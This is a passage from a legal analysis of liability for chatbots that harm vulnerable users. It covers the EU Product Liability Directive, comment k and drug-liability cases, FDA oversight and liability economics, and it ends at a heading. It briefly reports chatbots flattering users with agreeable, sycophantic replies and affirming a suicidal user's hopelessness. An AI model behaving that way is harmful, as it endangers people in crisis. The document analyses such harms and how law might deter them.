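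### Which directive governs a chatbot?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) keeps the 1985 Directive in force for products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. The new directive originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", so neither directive covered products released on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in May, fixed this by changing the date in the new directive to 8 December.

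"Placing on the market" means making a product available in the EU for the first time, whether or not anyone pays for it. ChatGPT has been available for years, so its developer could argue that the old rules still apply. Whether they do depends partly on updates, because the law treats a product that an update substantially modifies as a new product from that day.

Where product safety rules set no threshold, an update is substantial only if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing one or increase the risk. An update that gives a chatbot long-term memory could meet both. An update that only improves its replies to suicidal users probably would not, because it lowers the risk. A completely new model is likely to count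 as a new product in any case.

The date matters because lawyers have long disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 Directive, whereas the new Directive expressly includes it. According to the recitals (explanatory paragraphs that guide judges but do not bind them) in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software accessed through the cloud is also covered, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. For new chatbots, Europe has therefore settled whether software is a product or a service, a question that still divides American judges.

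### Are a chatbot's words "information"?

Developers could still make one promising argument, that a chatbot's reply is content and therefore not a product. The same recital that covers AI systems also states that "[i]nformation is not, however, to be considered a product". Its examples are the content of media files and e-books, and the mere source code of software.

An AI developer could cite a 2021 judgment about an Austrian newspaper, *Krone*, which had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The columnist had meant minutes, and a reader was hurt. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was unrelated to the paper as a physical object.

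A chatbot differs from a newspaper in ways that favour the claimant. A newspaper carries words that a person wrote, and does so equally well whether the advice is good or bad. A chatbot's software produces the words when it runs, and under the recital, software can cause damage "through its execution". Clara would argue that the program worked badly over a long conversation, and would use the dangerous reply as evidence. If the exclusion covered everything a chatbot writes, the decision to include AI systems whose only output is text would have little effect.

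The exclusion could still protect a developer in some cases. If a chatbot accurately reproduces an error from a published book, the fault looks more like the one in *Krone*. No court appears to have decided where to draw this line, which resembles the one Judge Conway drew in *Garcia* between an app's design and the ideas it expresses.

### What the claimant has to prove

A claimant under the Directive must prove damage, a defect and a causal link. Damage includes death, personal injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the recitals, a medical professional must be able to certify the condition, and it must affect the person's general state of health. Someone with diagnosed psychosis or depression could therefore sue without any physical injury, but someone who became attached to a chatbot and felt miserable when it changed probably could not. Whether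 bereaved relatives can claim for their own suffering depends on national law.

A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed between updates, but what it stores about a user can change how it answers that person, and a court could reasonably count that as learning too.

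The usual test is awkward to apply to such a product. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc points out that digital products with AI show "behavior", whereas traditional products have fixed conditions that a court can inspect. The law has standards for the behavior of people and companies, but not of products. The Directive's recitals partly address this by describing a legitimate expectation that makers design software to prevent "hazardous product behaviour". They conclude that a maker whose design allows unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

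Several of OpenAI's arguments in *Raine* would be weaker under these rules. A developer cannot use contract terms to limit its liability towards an injured person, so OpenAI's terms of use would not work as a waiver. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the recitals mention the predictable behaviour of children. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, so OpenAI could still argue about what Adam Raine did. But a developer could not reduce its liability by blaming a third party, which would help relatives of someone like Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her.

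#### Disclosure and presumptions

Most European courts give claimants much less access to an opponent's files than American courts do. Under Article 9, a claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The developer may have to compile new documents, such as a summary of how often its filters missed conversations like the claimant's. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

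The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then need only show that it is likely. The recitals name machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut every presumption, so the burden of proof does not fully shift, although in practice it nearly does.

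Under these rules, it is risky for a developer to argue that nobody can trace why its model wrote a given reply, because the argument helps the claimant show that ordinary proof would be excessively difficult. If the court then presumes a defect, the developer must rebut that presumption or establish a defence.

### How the new Directive changes the defence

Article 11(1)(e) keeps the defence but extends the period over which knowledge is judged. The 1985 version covered only what could be known when the maker put the product into circulation. The new one covers knowledge when the product was placed on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A product stays within its maker's control for as long as the maker can supply updates, which for a chatbot means as long as the service runs.

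The word "or" is ambiguous. A developer could argue that it need only prove that the defect was undiscoverable at release, whatever it learned later. That reading would make the added words nearly pointless. The recital on the defence mentions only the period of control, so a court will more likely require the developer to show that the defect remained undiscoverable throughout that period. The court would also have to disregard discoveries made after the injury, since they could not have helped the person already hurt.

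A separate defence, in Article 11(1)(c), excuses a maker if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of a safety update within the maker's control, so OpenAI could not have used it for something like the sycophantic update of April 2025. But Article 11(2) does not affect the development-risks defence, so a developer can still invoke that defence for a defect in an update if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect.

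### A failure discovered after release

Suppose a developer releases a new chatbot across the EU in February 2027. Its safeguards work well in testing but fail when a user in crisis switches back and forth between two languages. The chatbot then stops suggesting human help and agrees that the user's situation is hopeless. In June a university team publishes the problem. The developer finishes an update in August and releases it in October.

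The hardest case is a user injured in March, when nobody had described the failure. The developer would invoke the defence, and the claimant would answer that any team with two bilingual testers could have found the failure in an afternoon. If "could be discovered" covers everything that existing methods would have revealed, the defence will almost never help a chatbot developer, because someone typing the right messages can reveal any failure. A developer would prefer the question to be whether accessible research gave experts a reason to try that test.

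The second reading is fairer to developers, since nobody can test every conversation, but the defence would still be hard to establish. Earlier papers showing that safeguards weaken in some languages would probably defeat it. The German bottle case also suggests defining the danger broadly. If the known danger is that safeguards against encouraging suicide can fail in unusual conversations, the March failure is an instance of it. The developer would have the best chance if the failure had an entirely new cause.

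The defence fails if the user was injured in July, because the June paper was accessible and the developer still controlled the product. It does not matter that the developer's engineers had not yet found a remedy. The developer could have switched the chatbot to a fixed crisis message in mixed-language conversations while it worked on something better. It would have to argue instead that the chatbot was as safe as people were entitled to expect, or that the failure did not cause the injury.

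By September the developer had a fix but had not released it. The defence fails for the same reason as in July, and the claimant now has stronger evidence. The update alone does not prove her case, because under Article 7(3) a product is not defective merely because a better version exists. According to the recitals, the Directive also creates no duty to supply updates. But a developer that leaves a known danger in a running product is liable if the product is defective as a result, and it cannot defend itself by arguing that the failure to update came after the sale.

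If a user is injured in November despite the update, the danger is already known, so the developer still cannot use the defence. But if a company sells a model that people run on their own machines, and the owner negligently fails to install the update it offered, the court could reduce the compensation.

### How national laws treat the defence

The 1985 compromise led to different rules in different countries. Finland and Luxembourg left the defence out for all products. Spain excludes it for food and medicines, and France excludes it for products derived from the human body. The Netherlands adopted the defence for all products. Germany has it in its general product liability law but keeps a separate 1976 scheme for medicines, which the new Directive allows to continue. The bill that the German government approved in December 2025 to implement the Directive retained the general defence.

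France's 1998 law also allowed a maker to use the defence only if it had taken suitable steps once a defect came to light after sale. In 2002 the Court of Justice ruled that the 1985 Directive did not permit this extra condition. The new Directive achieves a similar result for any product that its maker can update, because it extends the relevant period to cover the time the maker controls the product.

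Under Article 18, a state that already excludes the defence can keep doing so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A developer sued in a state that keeps a full exclusion would be liable even for a defect that nobody could have discovered. A state can also introduce a new exclusion, but only if it covers specific categories of products, serves the public interest and goes no further than necessary. The state must also wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A rule for companion chatbots aimed at children would have a good chance of meeting these conditions, while one for all software might be too broad.

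States must change their national laws to comply with the Directive by the same date. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. National judges must interpret their existing law to fit the Directive as far as that law's wording allows, but the wording might not let them treat a cloud service as a product.

### The United Kingdom's review

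The new Directive does not apply to Great Britain, which still uses the 1987 Act and its version of the defence. According to Legal 500, the Act covers software built into a physical product, so someone injured by a chatbot in a browser would struggle to bring a claim under it. Northern Ireland may have to implement the Directive under its post-Brexit trading arrangements.

The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) report that specialist lawyers, insurers, industry and consumer groups had all raised concerns that the regime needs reform. CMS's *Product Liability reform* notes that the terms mention opacity and autonomy among the reasons AI claims may be difficult. The Law Commission's *Product liability* sets out provisional proposals, published for consultation on 8 October 2026. They would treat AI systems as products however people receive them, and create a rebuttable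 presumption of defect for cases with exceptional problems of evidence and a new framework for psychiatric harm.

The commissioners would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. The most important update would be to timing. The relevant time under the 1987 Act is the time of supply, which for a chatbot could mean the day it launched. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the commissioners expect to report late that year, so the law is unlikely to change before 2028.

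### Should the defence cover AI at all?

Izquierdo Grau, writing about the 2022 proposal for the Directive, argues that lawmakers should abolish the defence for products with AI or that courts should interpret it very narrowly. AI systems act unpredictably and with growing autonomy. If a maker can plead that it could not foresee what its system would do, he reasons, injured people will go without compensation for harms typical of the technology. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission had similarly recommended that makers of new digital technologies should not have the defence, partly because they can keep monitoring and updating their products after sale.

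Most of those who responded to the Commission's consultation opposed abolition, according to Izquierdo Grau. The recitals justify the defence as a fair division of risk. Supporters can borrow the argument about insurance from *Anderson*, and add that the defence is now so narrow that it excuses very little. (Its effect on investment in safety is a separate question.)

As in American warning cases, much depends on how narrowly a court defines the danger. If it looks only at a particular reply, Izquierdo Grau is right to worry. The German and English cases point towards a broader test of whether anyone knew of that kind of danger. The recital on unexpected behaviour also supports this test, although it concerns the definition of a defect and not the defence. Under the broader test, a developer cannot use the general unpredictability of AI as an excuse, because it is well known.

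The defence would still leave the first victims of a new danger to bear their own losses, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could hurt many people before anyone publishes research on the danger. Even when the defence fails, it can be expensive to fight because it calls for expert evidence about what was known at the time, which worried the judges in *Beshada*. Abolishing it for chatbots would spare claimants that expense and would cost developers little if, as seems likely, they would rarely win on it.

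Lawmakers are more divided over claims based on fault, which the Directive leaves to national law. The Commission has withdrawn a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that the centrist parties disagree about reviving the rules.

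## Do the rules for drugs and medical devices fit chatbots?

The rules for drugs and medical devices mostly don't fit chatbots. Unlike the European development-risks defence, American law excuses the makers of some useful products with a known danger that nobody can remove. But courts built that excuse around prescription drugs, which reach patients through a doctor and, nowadays, only after trials on people, whereas a general-purpose chatbot is available to anyone who signs up. The maker of a chatbot tested as a treatment for depression and prescribed by doctors would have a better claim to that protection, but the US drug regulator, the FDA, had not authorised one by autumn 2026.

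### Products that nobody can make safe

The excuse comes from comment k, an official note to section 402A of the Second Restatement. The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site reprints it in *§ 402A. Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm*. Comment k covers products that, "in the present state of human knowledge, are quite incapable of being made safe". Its main example is the Pasteur rabies vaccine, which could do serious damage but which people took because rabies would otherwise kill them. The seller of such a product escapes strict liability if it prepared the product properly and gave proper directions and warnings, and if the product's benefits justified its risk.

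This is very close to the argument that no fix was known. Comment k even covers new and experimental drugs that nobody has had time to prove safe, provided that "such experience as there is justifies the marketing". That wording would be very helpful to a chatbot developer, but the developer would still need some experience that counts in the product's favour.

States disagree about what a maker must prove. In Arkansas, according to Bates and Jackson (2023), comment k is a defence that requires the maker to prove that no feasible alternative design would have achieved the product's purpose at less risk. If Clara, the hypothetical user injured in June 2025, sued there, the chatbot's developer would have to prove that neither a session limit nor a crisis filter would have been such a design. California treats drug makers much more generously.

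### How California excused drug makers

The California Supreme Court's *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) concerned diethylstilbestrol, a drug that pregnant women took to prevent miscarriage. People whose mothers had taken it said it had injured them in the womb. The justices unanimously held that the maker of a prescription drug is not strictly liable for its design. The maker is liable if it prepared the drug improperly, or failed to warn of dangers it knew about or that science could reasonably have revealed at the time. It can also be sued for negligence.

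The manufacturers had argued that nobody can redesign a drug, because changing the formula makes it a different drug. The court doubted this, since a claimant might show that one component of DES did the damage and could have been left out, or that a less harmful drug would have worked as well. So the court excused drug makers because it thought strict liability would make useful drugs scarcer and more expensive, not because safer drugs were impossible.

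The justices distinguished drugs, which people may need to stay alive, from products such as lawnmowers and perfume, which make work easier or give pleasure. They also gave examples of how lawsuits had already affected the supply and price of drugs. The only anti-nausea drug for pregnant women had gone off the market because insuring it cost almost as much as it earned. A dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had risen from 11 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 went into an insurance reserve.

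That evidence supports the court's conclusion less than it appears to. The justices acknowledged that all this had happened even though nearly every state already followed comment k. They reasonably inferred that a harsher rule would make things worse, but the same facts suggest that comment k had not done much to keep drugs cheap and available.

An earlier California appeals court decision had required judges to decide drug by drug whether the benefits were exceptional and the risks unavoidable. The justices saw the attraction of this test, because it seemed unjust to give the maker of thalidomide the same protection as the makers of penicillin. But they rejected it because a company could not know in advance which standard would apply to its drug, and two judges might disagree about the same drug.

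Brodie, in *Products Liability*, criticised the result as a "blanket immunity" from strict liability for design. DES illustrates the problem, because a trial at the University of Chicago had found by 1953 that the drug did not prevent miscarriages. A court that applied comment k's own conditions to DES would therefore have had trouble finding a benefit that justified any risk.

A chatbot developer would prefer California's version, under which it would not have to prove that its own product was unavoidably unsafe. But the exception is narrow. In August 2026, the same court restated it and described strict liability for design as the rule for "products other than prescription drugs". California appeal courts have extended the exception to some implants, which patients also get only through a doctor. Some people turn to chatbots in despair, but many more use them to make work easier or for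 pleasure, as they do the lawnmower and the perfume.

#### The Third Restatement's version

Section 6(c) of the Third Restatement protects manufacturers even more. A drug or device has a defective design only if reasonable health-care providers who knew its risks and benefits "would not prescribe the drug or medical device for any class of patients". A drug that harms most people passes if it is the right choice for a small group. Nebraska's highest court refused to adopt this test in 2000, and critics complain that almost no drug on the market could fail it.

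The test makes some sense for drugs, since a doctor is supposed to keep each drug away from the patients it would hurt. It would give strange results without the doctor, because nearly every chatbot is good for somebody. A companion app that was dangerous for lonely teenagers would pass because some adults enjoyed it safely, even if nothing kept the teenagers out.

### Must a company release its safer product sooner?

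Comment k concerns a product that its maker cannot improve, whereas the California Supreme Court's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026) concerned a company that allegedly could have offered a better product and chose to wait.

In 2001 the FDA approved Gilead's HIV drug TDF, which could damage the kidneys and bones. Gilead had also invented a related drug, TAF, and compared the two in a 14-day trial with 30 people. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, started again in 2010 and won approval in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired. Roughly 23,000 people sued, according to Orrick's *Gilead Sciences Secures Landmark California Supreme Court* (2026). They said that Gilead had known TAF was safer and held it back to protect its profits. Gilead replied that the small trial had not shown a meaningful improvement.

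The claimants argued only that Gilead had been negligent in taking so long to develop TAF. They did not argue that TDF was defective, and they accepted that Gilead had disclosed the drug's side effects. The court ruled for Gilead on 3 August. It held that the maker of a drug that is not defective does not owe that drug's users a duty to speed up the development of a possibly safer one that has not been through large trials or won approval.

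The majority reasoned that a company cannot really know that a new drug is safer until those trials are finished. Fewer than one in eight medicines that enter human trials win approval. Even if a new drug is approved, a doctor might reasonably prefer the older one for a particular patient. The majority also worried that a company might stop studying backup drugs if early results could later be used to prove that it had delayed. Justice Evans dissented, arguing that the threat of liability is needed because a patent weakens a company's ordinary reasons to replace its own drug.

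Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* reports that the court did not decide what happens if the safer drug has already done well in large trials, or whether other industries owe a similar duty. (The firm represented industry groups that supported Gilead.) The ruling also did not change ordinary design claims, so a claimant can still use a safer alternative to prove that the product she used was negligently designed.

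That last point limits how much the case helps chatbot developers. Adam Raine's parents say that ChatGPT itself was defective, and Clara would say the same of the chatbot she used. *Gilead* would matter if a claimant conceded that the chatbot was acceptable and complained only that the developer was withholding a better one.

Even against that claimant, the court's reasoning applies only partly to chatbots. Like a drug maker, a developer cannot be sure that a half-tested model is safer, because a model that handles talk of suicide better may do worse at something else. But the developer doesn't need a regulator's permission to release the model, and no doctor has to choose it for each user. Gilead expected to spend about $100 million to bring TAF to market, and needed five years after it resumed development. By contrast, OpenAI measurably improved ChatGPT's responses to people in crisis between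 August and October 2025.

### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Most injury claims arise under state law, which federal law can override under a doctrine called preemption. A company whose product has been through federal review may therefore be able to stop a lawsuit before a court considers whether a safer design existed. Four US Supreme Court decisions show that this defense depends heavily on the kind of review.

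In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The FDA had approved the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding process for devices, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application. Congress had barred states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones for devices. The Supreme Court held that a jury verdict against the design would amount to such a requirement, so the claims failed. Patients can still sue a maker for breaking state rules that match the FDA's.

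*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) had the opposite outcome. Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through a shorter review, which took about 20 hours on average and mainly checked whether a device was equivalent to an older one. Since the FDA had never decided that the design was safe, a verdict against the design would not have contradicted the agency, and the suit went ahead.

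The leading drug case is *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. Wyeth, the drug's maker, argued that the FDA's approval of its label protected it from liability. The Supreme Court held that the maker remains responsible for its warnings and could have strengthened this one without waiting for permission. Approval would have protected Wyeth only with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

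Vaccines have their own system. After the price rises and withdrawals that worried the justices in *Brown*, Congress passed a law in 1986 that lets people injured by listed vaccines claim from a fund without proving fault. A small tax on each dose pays for the fund. In return, makers are not liable for side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the vaccine was properly prepared and carried proper warnings. Congress took this wording from comment k.

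Hannah Bruesewitz's parents said that a vaccine she received as a baby had caused her seizures and that a safer design would have avoided them. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the law bars all claims over a vaccine's design. It read "unavoidable" side effects to mean those that the maker's chosen design could not avoid, even if another design could have. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that this left nobody to make sure that manufacturers kept up with scientific advances.

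If a court applying comment k took a chatbot's design as given, almost any failure would count as unavoidable, because preventing it would require changing the model. But vaccine makers got that reading from a statute that also gave injured people another way to seek compensation.

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot cannot rely on any of these decisions. The chatbot has had less official review than Lora Lohr's pacemaker, and no federal agency has approved its design or warnings, so a jury would have no agency decision to contradict.

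### What drugs have that chatbots lack

| | Prescription drug | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before sale | Usually three phases, the last with several hundred to several thousand people | None required; developers choose their own tests |
| A professional who decides who gets it | A doctor | Nobody |
| Reports of injuries | The maker must report serious, unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days | No comparable federal duty |
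| A fixed formula | Yes | No; the developer can change it at any time |
| A compensation fund | For listed vaccines, not for drugs generally | None |

A general chatbot has none of the five. The lack of a doctor matters most under existing law. In *Brown*, the justices refused to apply the consumer-expectations test to drugs because patients get their expectations of a drug from their doctors, who know that every drug has risks. A chatbot's users get theirs from advertisements, friends and the chatbot itself. A doctor can also notice that a patient is getting worse and stop the treatment, which nobody was in a position to do during Clara's three weeks of conversation.

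Unlike a drug, a chatbot has no fixed formula. Its test results may stop being true at the next update, whereas a drug's trial results apply to every pill made afterwards. But a chatbot developer that finds a danger can often do something about it within days, while a drug maker usually cannot remove a dangerous side effect from the molecule. This makes it harder for the developer to call a danger unavoidable for long.

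Developers could build a better reporting system than the drug industry has, because they have records of the conversations. They would still miss many injuries, since users who hurt themselves usually stop typing. As a small start, a 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how often they have referred users to crisis services, though this figure won't show how many users were harmed.

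### What the best trial found

Under comment k, a product's benefits must justify its risks. The best evidence that a generative chatbot can help people with mental illness comes from Therabot, a system built at Dartmouth College. Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published the Therabot results in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

Researchers testing the chatbot Therabot recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a symptom questionnaire fell after four weeks by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list, and after eight weeks by 7.9 and 4.2. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. Participants given the chatbot used it for about six hours on average.

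These are large effects for a cheap treatment, but the comparison favors Therabot somewhat because the people on the waiting list knew they were getting no treatment and participants rated their own symptoms. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist or with ChatGPT.

A developer of a general chatbot cannot rely on these results. The Dartmouth team trained Therabot on conversations that clinicians had helped to write and review, so its training pushed it towards good therapy, whereas general chatbots learn partly from ratings that reward agreeable replies. The team also excluded people who were actively suicidal or psychotic, the groups at the centre of the lawsuits. Staff supervised the conversations and stepped in 15 times because they were worried about a participant's safety, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested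 a chatbot with human supervision, which most of the companies being sued do not provide.

It was also too small to detect rare harms. Suppose a chatbot leads one user in 1,000 to serious injury. If it had 500 million users, half a million people would be injured, but there is about a 90% chance that a group of 106 users would include none of them (0.999^106). To have a 95% chance of seeing even one such injury, researchers would need about 3,000 users, and far more to show that the chatbot had caused it. This is roughly why the last phase of drug trials is so large.

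Large developers could afford such a trial. In *Gilead*, the justices cited a median cost of $19 million for a late-stage drug trial. Recruiting would be easier for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but vulnerable people would have to give informed consent and researchers would need an emergency plan. OpenAI's small trial of its sycophantic update showed that users liked it, but a clinical trial would have to show that the chatbot was good for them.

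### What the FDA has decided so far

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) uses that approach for mental health. A developer can therefore largely avoid the rules by not claiming that its chatbot treats anything. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page from a company that sells a mental health app, says that FDA guidance allows wellness products to make claims about managing stress, but that a product no longer counts as a wellness product if it claims to help treat an anxiety disorder.

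No generative AI product has received full FDA authorisation. MedTech Dive reports a government spokesperson's statement that the agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices containing some AI, none of them generative. It also reports that commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT do not currently fall under the agency's purview.

In November 2025, the FDA's outside advisers discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression, according to Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair said at the start that the meeting was not about broadly available AI tools, so the advisers did not consider the chatbots that most people use.

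In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper ranks risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if makers monitored their products closely afterwards. The FDA did not say which functions make software a device, or how much evidence each level of risk requires.

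None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), and Covington's lawyers think formal rules could be months or years away. The FDA lists separate guidance on evidence for digital mental health devices as "under construction".

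Some therapy chatbots may reach patients sooner through TEMPO, an FDA pilot scheme. Under the scheme, the FDA can agree not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation while a company collects data on how its product performs. One participant, the London company Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* reports that the FDA plans to admit up to 40 participants.

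The pilot could produce the evidence that developers lack. It is unlikely to give them the protection from lawsuits recognised in *Riegel*, because a regulator can decide not to enforce a requirement without finding that a design is safe. Even full authorisation might not protect them. Moen reports that the four most recent digital treatments for psychiatric conditions, none of them generative AI, went through the equivalence process, which did not protect Medtronic in *Lohr*.

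### Should courts give chatbots a comment k of their own?

There is a serious case for applying these rules to chatbots. Nobody knows how to build a chatbot that never gives a dangerous reply, and many people want to use one anyway. According to a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, Congress's audit office, nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Some of them may have had no one else to ask. If developers faced strict liability whenever such a conversation went wrong, the cheapest response would be to have the chatbot refuse to discuss the subject, much as some vaccine makers left the market, and those refusals might hurt more people than they protected.

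A comment k rule would also leave injured people like Clara able to sue for negligence and for failure to warn of a danger that was known or knowable. Supporters could add that the drafters of comment k had new and experimental products in mind, and that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product is sold.

Testing only partly explains how drug makers came to have their legal protection. The American Law Institute approved comment k in May 1962, some months before Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked, and comment k does not mention federal approval. In *Brown*, the justices mentioned the FDA's review mainly as a source of delay. They were protecting the supply of medicines, and they did not ask whether anyone had tested DES properly.

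But the reply is right that the protection today depends on trials, labels and doctors. A court that excuses a drug's design can assume that trials have measured its benefits and common side effects, and that a doctor has read a label describing them. Without these safeguards, comment k's conditions are hard to meet. A developer cannot show that benefits justify a risk if it has measured neither in the people most exposed. A general notice about mistakes would also probably not count as the "proper directions and warning" that comment k requires, and Clara's developer would probably lose the protection for that reason alone.

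It is also awkward for a developer to ask for a medicine's legal treatment while denying that its product is a medicine. If it tells the FDA that its chatbot is not meant to treat anyone, it will find it hard to convince a jury that the chatbot's value as a treatment justifies the danger. The developer could instead cite other uses, such as homework and programming. But a crisis filter or an enforced break would leave nearly all of those uses intact, so they are a poor reason for omitting such a safeguard.

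A narrower rule would be easier to defend. Courts could do what Arkansas does and make the developer prove that no feasible design would have served the same purpose at less risk than the version the injured person used. They could also require a specific warning and trials that included vulnerable users. A developer that had added the available safeguards and was sued over the remaining failures might well qualify under this rule. The developer of a chatbot like Therabot, with a doctor choosing the patients and staff reading the messages, would have the best chance.

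## Which standard gives developers most reason to invest in safety?

In theory, strict liability gives developers the most reason to invest in safety. A developer that must pay for every injury its chatbot causes saves money whenever it finds a cheaper way to prevent injuries. If it must pay only for leaving out known safeguards, it may save money by not looking for new ones. In practice, this advantage depends on whether injured people can prove their cases and whether the developer could afford to pay them.

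Economists use "strict liability" to mean that a company pays for all the harm it causes, but American courts also require proof of a defect and, in states such as Texas, proof of a feasible safer design.

### Care and supply

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard model. A company spends x on precautions. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. The best level of spending for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm.

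Under strict liability the company pays both parts of that sum, so it chooses the best level of care out of self-interest. Under negligence it pays nothing for accidents if it meets the court's standard. If the court sets the standard at the best level, meeting it costs less than falling short and paying for the accidents, so the company again chooses that level. Both rules therefore produce the same amount of care if courts make no mistakes.

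Courts are more likely to make mistakes under negligence than under strict liability because they need more information. They have to work out what the company did and what it should have done, as well as how much harm followed. Some kinds of care are also very hard for a court to observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. Similarly, a court can see whether a chatbot had a crisis filter, but it cannot easily tell how hard the engineers tried to build a better one. Strict liability rewards that effort even though courts can't easily measure it.

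Negligence also leads companies to supply too much of a risky product. Suppose that each month, for each user, a companion app costs $6 to run with every reasonable safeguard and still causes an average of $5 in harm. Under negligence, a careful developer pays for none of that harm. It can charge $7, and someone who values the app at $8 will buy it, even though it costs society $11. Under strict liability, the developer would have to charge at least $11, and that person would not buy it.

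Many chatbots are free, so a higher price cannot deter their users. But a developer that paid for all injuries would still want to exclude groups whose injuries cost it more than it earns from their use. Courts have been unwilling to treat "do not sell it to minors" as an alternative design, but strict liability could give a developer a financial reason to adopt that policy.

Liability matters less when users understand the danger. Shavell shows that if they knew exactly how risky each chatbot was, they would pay less for the dangerous ones, and developers would take enough care without any lawsuits. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, notes that people tend to overestimate small risks of death but are more likely to underestimate hidden risks. Market pressure is a weak substitute for liability for chatbot harms because few users can see that safeguards weaken over a long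 conversation, and some may prefer the agreeable replies that harm them.

### Will a developer pay to look for a fix?

In the model so far, the company knows which precautions work. That assumption doesn't fit a developer that says no fix was known, because finding one would have meant paying for research with an uncertain result.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot is expected to cause $100 million of harm. Research costing $20 million has an even chance of finding a fix, which would cost another $10 million to install and would prevent all the harm. If the developer does the research, the average total cost is 20 + (½ × 10) + (½ × 100), or $75 million. If it does not, the total is $100 million. The research is worth doing, but whether the developer does it depends on which of these costs the law makes it pay.

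| Rule | Developer's average cost with research | Cost without research | Does it do the research? | What a court must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $75 million | $100 million | Yes | Whether the chatbot caused the harm, and how much |
| Liability only for omitting known fixes | $25 million | Nothing | No | Also whether a fix was known and worth its cost |
| Liability for failing to do worthwhile research, as well as for omitting known fixes | $25 million | $100 million | Yes | Also whether the research looked worthwhile before anyone knew the result |

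The $25 million is the cost of the research plus half the cost of the fix. Under either version of negligence, a developer that searches for a fix and finds none has met its duty, so the injured people bear the harm.

If the law requires only known fixes, a developer is not liable for harm that an undiscovered fix would have prevented. A developer that did the research anyway would spend $25 million on average to protect other people, and it could be liable if it found a fix and didn't install it.

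Shavell (1992) analysed this problem formally in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarise his results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. Strict liability leads companies to acquire the right amount of information and take the right amount of care, while under negligence the outcome varies with the details of the rule, including whether liability depends on the decision to become informed.

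#### The difficulty of judging research

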